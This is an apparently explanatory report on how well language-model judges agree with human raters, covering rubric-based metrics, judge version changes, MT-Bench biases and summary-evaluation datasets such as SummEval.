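For each conversation, a person wrote one yes-or-no question about the final reply, simple enough for current models to answer. If the user had mentioned a peanut allergy, the question might be whether the suggested meal is free of peanuts. With these questions, judges matched experienced human raters 93% of the time. Judges given only the conversation and asked whether the reply was good matched the raters 36% of the time.

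If those verdicts were also pass or fail, 36% is worse than tossing a coin. The judges may have passed most replies that people failed. The leading models of the time got less than half of the test right, so a judge that missed the same details would approve many bad answers. *MultiChallenge* gives a similar explanation: models that struggle with the test can't be trusted to grade it.

The question helps so much because its author has already identified what a response might get wrong, so the judge only has to check for peanuts. With Google's multi-turn metric, a model has to detect the allergy and determine that it matters, which is close to the task that the models did poorly on. Newer models should do better, but the 93% comes from questions written by people and isn't evidence for generated ones.

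*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version for spoken conversations, replaced the single question with a set of small yes-or-no criteria. Its contributors wrote the criteria only after a model had failed in a conversation, so they knew at least one mistake to check for. Every model then received the same conversation history and replied to the final message.

Seeing actual responses also seems to help when a model writes the rubric. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which a model writes criteria in one step. Most of the rubrics had at least seven criteria, many of them redundant. When they removed a few criteria at random from the training data and retrained their judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points, from 95.65%.

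Redundant criteria do more harm in a passing rate, where each criterion counts separately. If the dinner rubric also required that the meals suit someone who avoids nuts, Response A would fail twice for the same cashews and drop from 80% to 67%. This duplicate happens to add weight to a fault that deserves it, but another could as easily have doubled the penalty for the missing table.

Liu and colleagues' alternative starts with two responses, one known to be better. A model compares them on the relevant qualities and must quote the text behind each judgment. It then writes a short rubric from the differences. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it chose the better response. They used 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write rubrics.

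With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge without special training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks of paired responses. A rival rubric-based judge four times its size averaged 83.5%. On the hardest part of one benchmark, the gap widened to 81.1% against 70.4%. The two systems differ in more than their rubrics, so better criteria can't explain the whole gain. This rubric writer is also given both responses, whereas Google's is given only the request.

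*MultiChallenge* and *CDRRM* use different tasks and measures, so they don't settle whether models write criteria as well as people do. Both support using criteria that address the mistakes responses actually make. A developer who saves a rubric should therefore read some bad responses before editing it, then check the judge's verdicts against human ones. Clearer wording alone may not make the judge agree more with people, as *Agreement Without Alignment* found.

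### New versions and new judges

An adaptive metric can change even if the developer's code doesn't, because the service selects the latest version by default. Google Cloud previously listed Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for general quality and instruction following, but the latest versions use Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) dates from May, so scores from early 2026 almost certainly came from a different judge than scores from the latest versions.

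For these metrics, the upgrade also changes the model that writes the criteria. Saving a rubric keeps the criteria the same but not the judge, so a developer who wants to keep both also has to specify the metric's version, such as `general_quality_v1`. Google requires the older version in regions without Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a company's offices in different regions could get different scores for the same responses.

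The safety metric changed more drastically. In version 1, a score of 1 meant safe and 0 meant unsafe, but in version 3, 1 means the response violated at least one policy and 0 means it violated none. If 97 of 100 responses are safe and both versions agree on which ones, the average falls from 0.97 to 0.03. A release rule that requires an average of at least 0.95 would now reject this model and approve one that violated a policy in at least 95% of its responses.

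Version 3 also adds policies on violence and medical advice and no longer lists personal information, which version 1 covered, so subtracting the new score from 1 doesn't recover the old one. Google's July 2026 announcement still lists personal information among the safety metric's policies, so developers who need that check should test whether the metric catches it.

Changing the judge model can also change results, even when the scale and criteria stay the same. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had language models write the user's next message in a conversation, and a judge decided whether each message was a genuine reaction to the chatbot's reply. When they replaced the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, with the larger GPT-5.4-mini and judged the same 7,815 messages again, the share judged genuine fell from 26.6% to 18.5%.

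The two judges agreed on 81.7% of messages, with a kappa of 0.480. These figures imply that about 13% of the messages lost the "genuine" label and 5% gained it. The change varied widely between models. The rate for gpt-oss-120b dropped from 21.2% to 4.8% on one set of conversations and from 43.0% to 16.1% on another, while rates for the Qwen models stayed about the same or rose slightly. Subtracting eight points from every old score would therefore not have corrected the comparison. Shekkizhar and colleagues warned against relying on gpt-oss-120b's earlier lead.

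The lower rate was probably closer to the truth. In two sets of 100 messages that AI researchers labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time (kappa 0.726), compared with 73.0% (kappa 0.311) for GPT-5.4-nano. On the harder set, the largest model, the full GPT-5.4, agreed with people 77% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4-mini. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model, because the researchers had picked many of the messages on which it disagreed with GPT-5.4-nano, and at most one of those two could match the human label.

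Judging whether a message is a genuine reaction is a different task from grading a summary, so the shift may be a different size with Google's metrics. A developer can measure it by running both versions of the judge on a few hundred stored responses with the same saved rubric. Human labels on the responses where they disagree would show which version to trust.

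## MT-Bench, UPHELD and the agreement of chat judges with people

Much of the confidence in language-model judges comes from a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons between chatbots' answers. That figure depends heavily on which comparisons are counted, and the judges and chatbots used are now obsolete. Newer studies of chat judges report both very high and very low agreement, depending on the judge's task and how much people agree with each other.

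### The MT-Bench experiment

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns, so the chatbot must build on its first answer. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

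Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

GPT-4 judged the same answers with two templates. The pairwise template lists six qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and calls for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge not to let the order, length or names of the answers influence it. The single-answer template lists the same qualities and calls for a score from 1 to 10. Neither template defines the qualities or explains what a score such as 4 or 7 means, so both are much less detailed than Google's.

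At first, the researchers put each turn of the two-turn questions in a separate prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes mixed up who had said what. In one case, the user asked for a plan based on the chatbot's second example. GPT-4 looked up the second example in the other chatbot's answer and marked down a correct reply. Showing both full conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such mistakes.

### What happens to the ties

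The figure of over 80% leaves out ties. For answers to the first turn, the results were:

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (scores from 1 to 10) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties raises the agreement between GPT-4 and people from 66% to 85% because it removes the most common kind of disagreement, in which one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. This happened in 24% of comparisons. They chose the same winner in about 54% and opposite winners in 10%, and both called a tie in 12%.

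Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose. The 10% is reassuring for a developer who wants to know how often the judge will pick the wrong model, but the 66% is the relevant figure for one who wants to know whether two versions of a chatbot differ at all.

The people and the judge also used ties differently. The voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders and got a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. An unreliable judge therefore produces many ties, and leaving them out makes it look better. This is clear in a second test, on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena:

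| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Without ties, the three judges look almost equally good. But GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 got there with far fewer usable comparisons.

GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on how closely matched the chatbots were, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. MT-Bench included some very unequal pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, which raised the average. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a developer compares successive versions of a model. This makes the low kappas that Han and Kim found on Chatbot Arena votes less surprising, even though their judges were much newer.

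GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% agreement between two people, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. So a judge can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority. One that always did would have agreed with individual raters 90% of the time, five points more than GPT-4.

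When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed them its explanation. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of these disagreements were probably human oversights, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right the first time.

### Position, length and self-preference in 2023

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which gave 80 pairs of similar answers. Each judge then saw every pair in both orders:

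| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same in 98.8% of cases. Verdicts were consistent for 86% of math and coding questions but only 36% of humanities questions, where there is more room for taste.

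Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers had little effect. GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5% with a shorter prompt that left out both this warning and the request for an explanation. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because it favoured whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the two assistants.

The researchers also suggested randomising the order of the answers, instead of judging every pair twice and counting conflicting verdicts as ties. This halves the number of judgements and corrects the average over a large dataset, but any single verdict may still be wrong because of the order. Adding three examples to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. The examples made GPT-3.5 favour the second answer instead of the first.

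The test for length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten items with every point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two, although the prompt told the judges to ignore length. The test covers only one crude kind of padding. It doesn't show how a judge would treat the more common case of a long answer with a little extra information.

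The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself at all. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. Self-preference is hard to isolate because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

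Wrong answers in the chatbots' responses could also mislead the judges. In one example, a customer buys books costing $280 in total. One chatbot answered $115 and another $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct, although it answered $280 when given only the question. On ten math questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before judging cut this to six. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then pasting that solution into the judge template as a reference answer, cut it to three. This remedy only works on questions that the judge can answer, because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself.

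### The same biases in newer judges

The judges in these tests are several generations old, so their results don't show how large position and length bias are today. A developer can easily measure both, by swapping the order of the answers for position bias, and by padding some answers with repetition and counting how often the judge prefers them for length bias.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference more recently, testing 21 judges on artificial conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in pairs, with a deliberate flaw in one of each pair, and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set with the same instructions, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

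A change of five to eight places out of 21 is large, even allowing for the small size of the second set, which had 107 usable pairs. It differs somewhat from the bias that Zheng and colleagues were looking for, because in RankJudge the same model writes both conversations in a pair, so a preference for its own style wouldn't help a judge choose the better one. A likelier explanation is that a model more easily recognises flaws that it wrote itself. The result is a good reason not to let one model both write a test and take it, but it doesn't show how many extra wins a 2026 judge would give its own answers over a competitor's.

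### What synthetic conversations can test

RankJudge has one great advantage over human votes, which is that the right answer is known in advance. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same source, such as a machine-learning paper, a biomedical abstract or a company's annual report. The flaw appears in exactly one turn and belongs to one of seven types:

- contradicting an earlier answer
- evading the question
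- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
- inventing an answer that the source doesn't contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the source answers

The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. This is stricter than MT-Bench, where a judge could agree with a person for different reasons.

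The test separates judges well. Tang and colleagues rated them with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The scores ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Judges were best at detecting invented answers and needless refusals, and worst at detecting disorganised replies and failures to ask for clarification. The weakest judges tended to label almost any flaw as evasion.

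Rewriting the template may not fix an inaccurate judge. Opus 4.7 was the leading Claude model at the time but ranked below Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, so the researchers tried four new prompts on it, with category hints, an explicit comparison, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None raised its accuracy to the level that Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.6 reached with the ordinary prompt, so a developer would have done better to choose another judge. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which adjusts its own thinking time, often thinks too little before it answers.

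RankJudge measures whether a judge finds a planted flaw, but people didn't decide that the flawed conversation was worse. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, about 14%. They removed these, along with the 5% of pairs that judges found hardest, because the bad labels were concentrated there. The check shows that most of the flaws are where they should be, but not how much users would mind them.

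Real comparisons are also messier, since one reply may be warmer and the other more complete, or both may contain different kinds of mistakes. RankJudge excludes such cases by design, because every pair has exactly one flaw and the flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length. So it can't be used to test whether a judge weighs faults as people do, or whether it favors long answers.

Some flaws are also hard to produce deliberately. Of 174 pairs meant to contain a disorganised reply, the automatic checks rejected 130 because the reply wasn't disorganised enough or had some other problem, and only 30 were included in the final test. A judge's score is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises disorganised replies. RankJudge is best for ruling out weak judges before paying for human ratings.

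### UPHELD and disagreement among raters

People often disagree when rating chat, and Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) measured how much this affects a judge in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to produce about 800 conversations on everyday matters, such as choosing a phone, planning a trip or cancelling a subscription. Language models then wrote the next turn from a certain point in each conversation. The resulting dataset, UPHELD, has about 30,700 of these turns, each rated by five people.

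The raters saw the conversation so far, the human writer's next turn and the model's version. They answered three questions:

- **Content:** does the model's turn convey the same information as the writer's? (1 to 5)
- **Style:** do the two sound like the same person? (three levels)
- **Reasonableness:** is the model's turn a reasonable way to continue? (yes or no)

Raters in a pilot study struggled to say which of two sensible replies was more reasonable, so the researchers made that a yes-or-no question.

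Even with detailed instructions, the raters' average kappa was only 0.33. All five gave the same score to about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how many raters had chosen the most common score, then counted how often a judge matched that score. One version of the judge used a Likert scale, meaning numbered levels from 1 to 5, and another answered yes or no:

| Raters who chose the most common score | Likert judge | Yes-or-no judge |
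|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Both versions did worse as the raters disagreed more. That is partly unavoidable, because when five people are split, there may be no correct score. But in the bottom row, where all five raters chose the same score, the Likert judge still gave a different one in 37% of cases. Human disagreement can't explain those misses, although some may have been by a single point.

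The yes-or-no judge leads partly because it has fewer options, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. If we correct for chance as kappa does and assume that every answer is equally common, the yes-or-no judge still leads on unanimous items, with about 0.86 to the Likert judge's 0.54. This correction is rough because answers are rarely spread that evenly. A yes or no also gives less information than a Likert rating, because it can't distinguish a slightly incomplete reply from a useless one.

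The unanimous items were probably easier in other ways. To check the raters, the researchers included some random replies and some rewordings of the writer's own turn, and people agreed most about these. Almost any judge should recognise a random reply, so the figure of 0.93 is probably too high for a working chatbot's replies.

Across all items, the judges did poorly. On content, the best of four judge prompts correlated at 0.40 with the human scores. A much simpler method, which turns the reply and a reference into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measures how close the lists are, reached 0.58. This is weaker evidence against chat judges than it seems, because the raters were also comparing replies with a reference. Most chat judges have to decide whether a reply is good without seeing one.

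That makes the question about reasonableness the closest to ordinary chat grading, and the judges' correlations on it were between 0.00 and 0.13. But people considered more than 80% of each real chatbot's replies reasonable. With so few bad replies, even a good judge would struggle to achieve a high correlation.

A single reference may also lead to low scores for good replies that take another approach. In reply to a customer choosing a vehicle, the human writer recommended a particular pickup truck, while a model asked about passengers, fuel and budget. One rater gave the model's reply the lowest score on all three questions, though many customers would find it useful. To defend the method, Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 turns from UPHELD, and the two had similar content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that GPT-4o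 tends to give similar replies to the same practical question, but another model or person might still give an equally good answer that doesn't resemble the writer's.

The judge prompts also had faults. One yes-or-no prompt asks whether the reply contains the same information as the reference, but the version that also requests an explanation asks whether the reply seems natural and human. Correlation on content was 0.40 for the first version and 0.23 for the second, but this doesn't show the effect of requesting an explanation, because the question also changed. The two Likert prompts are more alike, and requesting an explanation made little difference (0.28 with it, 0.26 without).

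The raters and the judges also had different instructions. Raters could give a wordy reply no more than a 3 for content, even if it included everything in the reference, while the judges' prompts didn't mention wordiness. This difference doesn't seem to explain the low agreement, because the judge's correlation on content fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36, when the researchers gave it the raters' full instructions.

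### ToolTurns, where success and quality come apart

People and judges seem to agree more when the question is concrete. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that can look things up with software tools. A simulated user makes a vague request, such as asking when "the big game" is, then makes two further requests after the assistant answers. For each request, a judge decides whether the assistant fully met the user's need. Separate prompts grade the whole conversation on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

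The judge and human annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on success and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on the five qualities. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close, here with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between them. Partial credit often raises kappa on a scale with several levels, so the lower figure suggests that quality was harder to agree on.

Ranking the assistants by quality score also gave a different order from ranking them by success rate, with a rank correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall quality score but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. In one conversation, a user wanted to know about a Samsung phone, but the tool's list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests but scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality because it was brief and said nothing false. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database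 wasn't working and described the phone from its own knowledge. It met all three requests, according to the judge, but scored 0.60 for quality.

The success judge is given only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request, so it can miss relevant information from earlier requests. In one case, an assistant correctly reported the balance of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. On the next request, it repeated the figures after another tool had returned an empty list, and the judge marked them as made up. The figures weren't invented, though the answer may still have been wrong because the two tools disagreed. GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023 when it was shown one turn at a time.

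All nine assistants did worse on later requests than on the first one, and the missing conversation history may be part of the reason. The judge alleged unsupported claims in 7.3% of the cases it failed on first requests and 16.5% of those it failed on later requests. Gholami and colleagues warn that they haven't established how much the missing history affects the scores. Google's chat template includes the whole conversation, so a judge using it should be less likely to mistake supported claims for unsupported ones.

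The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which came second to last in RankJudge. Its kappa of 0.68 suggests that a judge can be poor at diagnosing subtle flaws and still be useful for judging whether an assistant succeeded. It was also one of the nine assistants, and it ranked itself last for success. This is weak evidence against self-preference, though, because it often broke the rules for submitting an answer, which would have lowered its score with any judge.

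### High agreement and low kappa in ES-MemEval

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, studied chatbots that offer emotional support over many months and have to remember what a user told them earlier. GPT-4o rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. To check it, the researchers compared its ratings with human ones on 30 examples from each of two versions of the chatbot Mistral-24B:

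| What the chatbot could see | Exact agreement | Average difference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 70.0% | 0.40 points | 0.57 |
| Selected past conversations | 86.7% | 0.17 points | 0.19 |

The version with higher agreement has the lower kappa because of a ceiling effect. People gave nearly all of its conversations the top score, so there was little variation in the scores for a judge to match.

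Suppose a judge and a person each rate 30 conversations. Both give a 5 to 25 of them and a 4 to one. For two of the other four, the judge gives a 4 and the person gives a 5, and for the last two the scores are reversed. They agree on 26 of 30, or 86.7%. But each gives a 5 to 90% of the conversations, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is just 0.26. A judge that gave every conversation a 5 would match the person on 27, one more than the judge in this example.

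A ceiling in the scores makes both exact agreement and the average difference look better than they should. Chen and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call these measures the better guides here and say they show reasonable agreement with people. The low kappa doesn't prove that the judge is bad, either, because the sample has almost no poor conversations with which to test whether it would recognise one.

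The judge's own ratings have a similar problem. GPT-4o simulated the users, rated the conversations and was also one of the chatbots. As a chatbot with access to past conversations, it received a perfect average of 5.00 on all three qualities. Self-preference might have contributed, but Mistral-24B scored 4.90 with selected past conversations, so both were too near the top of the scale for the ratings to show much difference.

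The researchers had also tested the chatbots without access to past conversations, and GPT-4o's average rating for Mistral-24B's memory in those tests was only 1.42. Having people rate some of those conversations too would have been a better check, because it would have shown whether they agreed with GPT-4o about the bad ones.

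## SummEval and the agreement of summary judges with people

Many published figures on summary judges come from one dataset, SummEval. Two panels of people rated its summaries, and their ratings are almost unrelated, so a judge that agrees with one panel can't agree with the other. Systems from 2017 to 2019 wrote the summaries, and they made cruder mistakes than current models do.

### Four criteria and two panels

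Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Coherence:** whether the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole.
- **Consistency:** whether the article supports every statement in the summary.
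- **Fluency:** whether each sentence is grammatical and free of formatting and capitalisation errors.
- **Relevance:** whether the summary contains the important content, without repetition or excess.

Consistency is close to groundedness, the first priority in Google's summary rubric. SummEval has no measure of instruction following, the second priority, because the systems received only an article and no user request.

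Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks. After one round of rating, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.413 among the experts, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.492. The experts then reviewed scores more than two points away from a colleague's, this time with the others' scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.713.

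Part of that rise must come from corrected mistakes, such as an invented fact that one expert had missed. Part may come from experts deferring to one another, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average. Because the three experts did not reach 0.713 by working independently, it is a demanding target for a judge that rates each summary alone.

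Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how the panels differed. One was faultless, and the experts gave it 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another claimed that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts' average for consistency fell to 2.0, but the crowdworkers' was 3.4. The third contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but still 5.0 for consistency. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency, as if they had noticed a fault and lowered all their scores for it. Across the whole dataset, the correlation between the two panels' average scores was close to 0.

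### G-Eval step by step

The best-known judge tested on SummEval is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*. It grades one criterion at a time:

1. The developer writes a short description of the task and defines the criterion.
2. A language model reads both and writes its own evaluation steps.
3. The judge receives the description, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the score.
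4. A program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each.

The second step saves work, but its output needs checking. For coherence, the generated steps included checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which is a test of relevance.

The last step averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, to reduce ties between summaries. Ties are common because language models tend to give most summaries the same score, often a 3, and rarely use decimals even when the prompt requests them. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*, the final score is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *s*. A judge that puts 10% on a 2, 60% on a 3 and 30% on a 4 therefore gives 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings of each summary and used the share of each score instead.

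With GPT-4 as the judge, the Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

| Criterion | G-Eval | ROUGE-1 (shared words) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.167 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.160 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | 0.115 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.326 |

The paper gives G-Eval's average correlation as 0.514, although these four figures average 0.536. Removing the generated steps lowered the reported average only to 0.500, and removing the probability weighting lowered it only to 0.502. Most of the improvement over word counting must have come from GPT-4 itself and the definitions of the criteria. These results were the best of their time, but few people would choose this judge now.

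Liu and colleagues also found that G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those of freelance writers, even where people had preferred the writers' versions. This looks like bias towards machine-written text, but people barely agreed with each other (alpha was 0.07), so it is hard to tell how often the judge was wrong.

### One judge and two panels

Narayanan turned the disagreement between SummEval's panels into a test of judges. The judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They used G-Eval's probability weighting, and each judge's scores were the same whichever panel they were compared with. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest:

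| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's scores correlate with the experts' scores in the first column but hardly at all with the crowd's in the second. A weak judge can't explain the difference, because the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Larger models didn't agree more with the crowd either. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion parameters, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

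The last column shows that each crowdworker's scores predicted the average of the other four well, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random.

Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by the system that wrote the summary, and how much by the article. The share explained by the system would be 0 if every system had the same average score, and 1 if each system always received its own fixed score. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, chance alone produces a share of about 0.009 for the system and about 0.062 for the article.

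| Raters | Explained by system | Explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |

The crowd workers' scores varied somewhat from article to article but did not detectably depend on which system wrote the summary. A developer who used them to pick the best summariser would be choosing more or less at random.

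Reliability, the usual check on human ratings, doesn't catch this. It measures how closely another group of similar raters should reproduce a panel's averages. For coherence, it was 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, so both panels pass. Researchers sometimes correct a judge's correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of their reliability. Here, that would raise the judge's correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033. The correction can adjust for random error, but not for raters consistently measuring something other than what was intended.

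It is unclear what the crowdworkers were measuring. Narayanan ruled out summary length, and also a halo effect, since the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts' overall scores. Differences between source articles explain too little of the crowdworkers' agreement, so most of it must concern individual summaries. One possibility is that someone accidentally attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article. The crowdworkers would then still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores would no longer depend on which system wrote the summary. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published alphas, but such a mix-up would not change alpha within a panel. This is speculation, and asking new crowdworkers to rate a hundred of the summaries would test it.

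The choice of panel would matter even if the near-zero correlations were an accident. Freitag and colleagues found in 2021, as Narayanan notes, that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked machine-translation systems quite differently. SummEval's panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts had a second round. A published agreement figure should therefore also come with a description of how the raters worked.

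### Strict judges

A judge can also disagree with the expert panel simply by being stricter. Alpha, unlike correlation, counts this as disagreement, which probably explains a strange result for fluency. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared two 27-billion-parameter judges with the median expert on 320 SummEval summaries:

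| Criterion | Gemma 3 (alpha) | Qwen 3.5 (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The negative alpha is more likely to come from judges marking nearly everything down than from judges preferring badly written summaries. SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, and Haldar and colleagues point out that their rubric asked for text without formatting problems. Suppose the experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, and a judge takes two points off each for the missing capitals. The judge's scores are then nine 3s and a 2, which gives a perfect correlation of 1 but an alpha of −0.74. Narayanan's positive correlation for fluency, from a different judge, fits this explanation.

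The judges' activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it reads, also contained better information than their scores. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from each judge's activations. On fluency, the predictions reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The statistical model had also learned from 1,280 summaries how generous the experts were, so these results don't prove that the judges had assessed fluency correctly and then misreported it.

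Capitalization can't fully explain the low agreement on fluency, though. For code summaries on which the human raters were unanimous, He and colleagues found alphas of only 0.20 to 0.40 for fluency, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for adequacy.

### Which summaries stay hard to judge

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, separated strictness from other disagreement with a method from educational testing, where the same essay can get different marks from a strict examiner and a lenient one. The method, a many-facet Rasch model, estimates how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

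log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = summary quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold

Criterion severity measures how hard it is to get a high score on a criterion such as coherence, and the threshold measures how hard it is to move up from a particular score. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 for a lenient rater choosing between a 3 and a 4. The odds in favour of the 4 are then about 2.7 to 1. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds are even. Because every rater scored the same summaries, the model can separate low scores due to a strict rater from low scores due to bad summaries.

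Cong and colleagues fitted this model once to SummEval's eight human raters and once to 17 open-weight judges with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They call the average gap between the predicted and actual scores for a summary on one criterion its residual hardness. For example, if the model predicts a 4.2 from one judge and a 3.4 from another, and they give a 3 and a 4, the gaps are 1.2 and 0.6, and the residual hardness is 0.9.

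People and judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which were hard to judge (a Spearman correlation of 0.09). Leaving out the crowdworkers and the ten smallest judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, which again suggests how much the panel matters, but the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

The two groups also struggled with different criteria. Here, "hard" means above the median hardness for that group:

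| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
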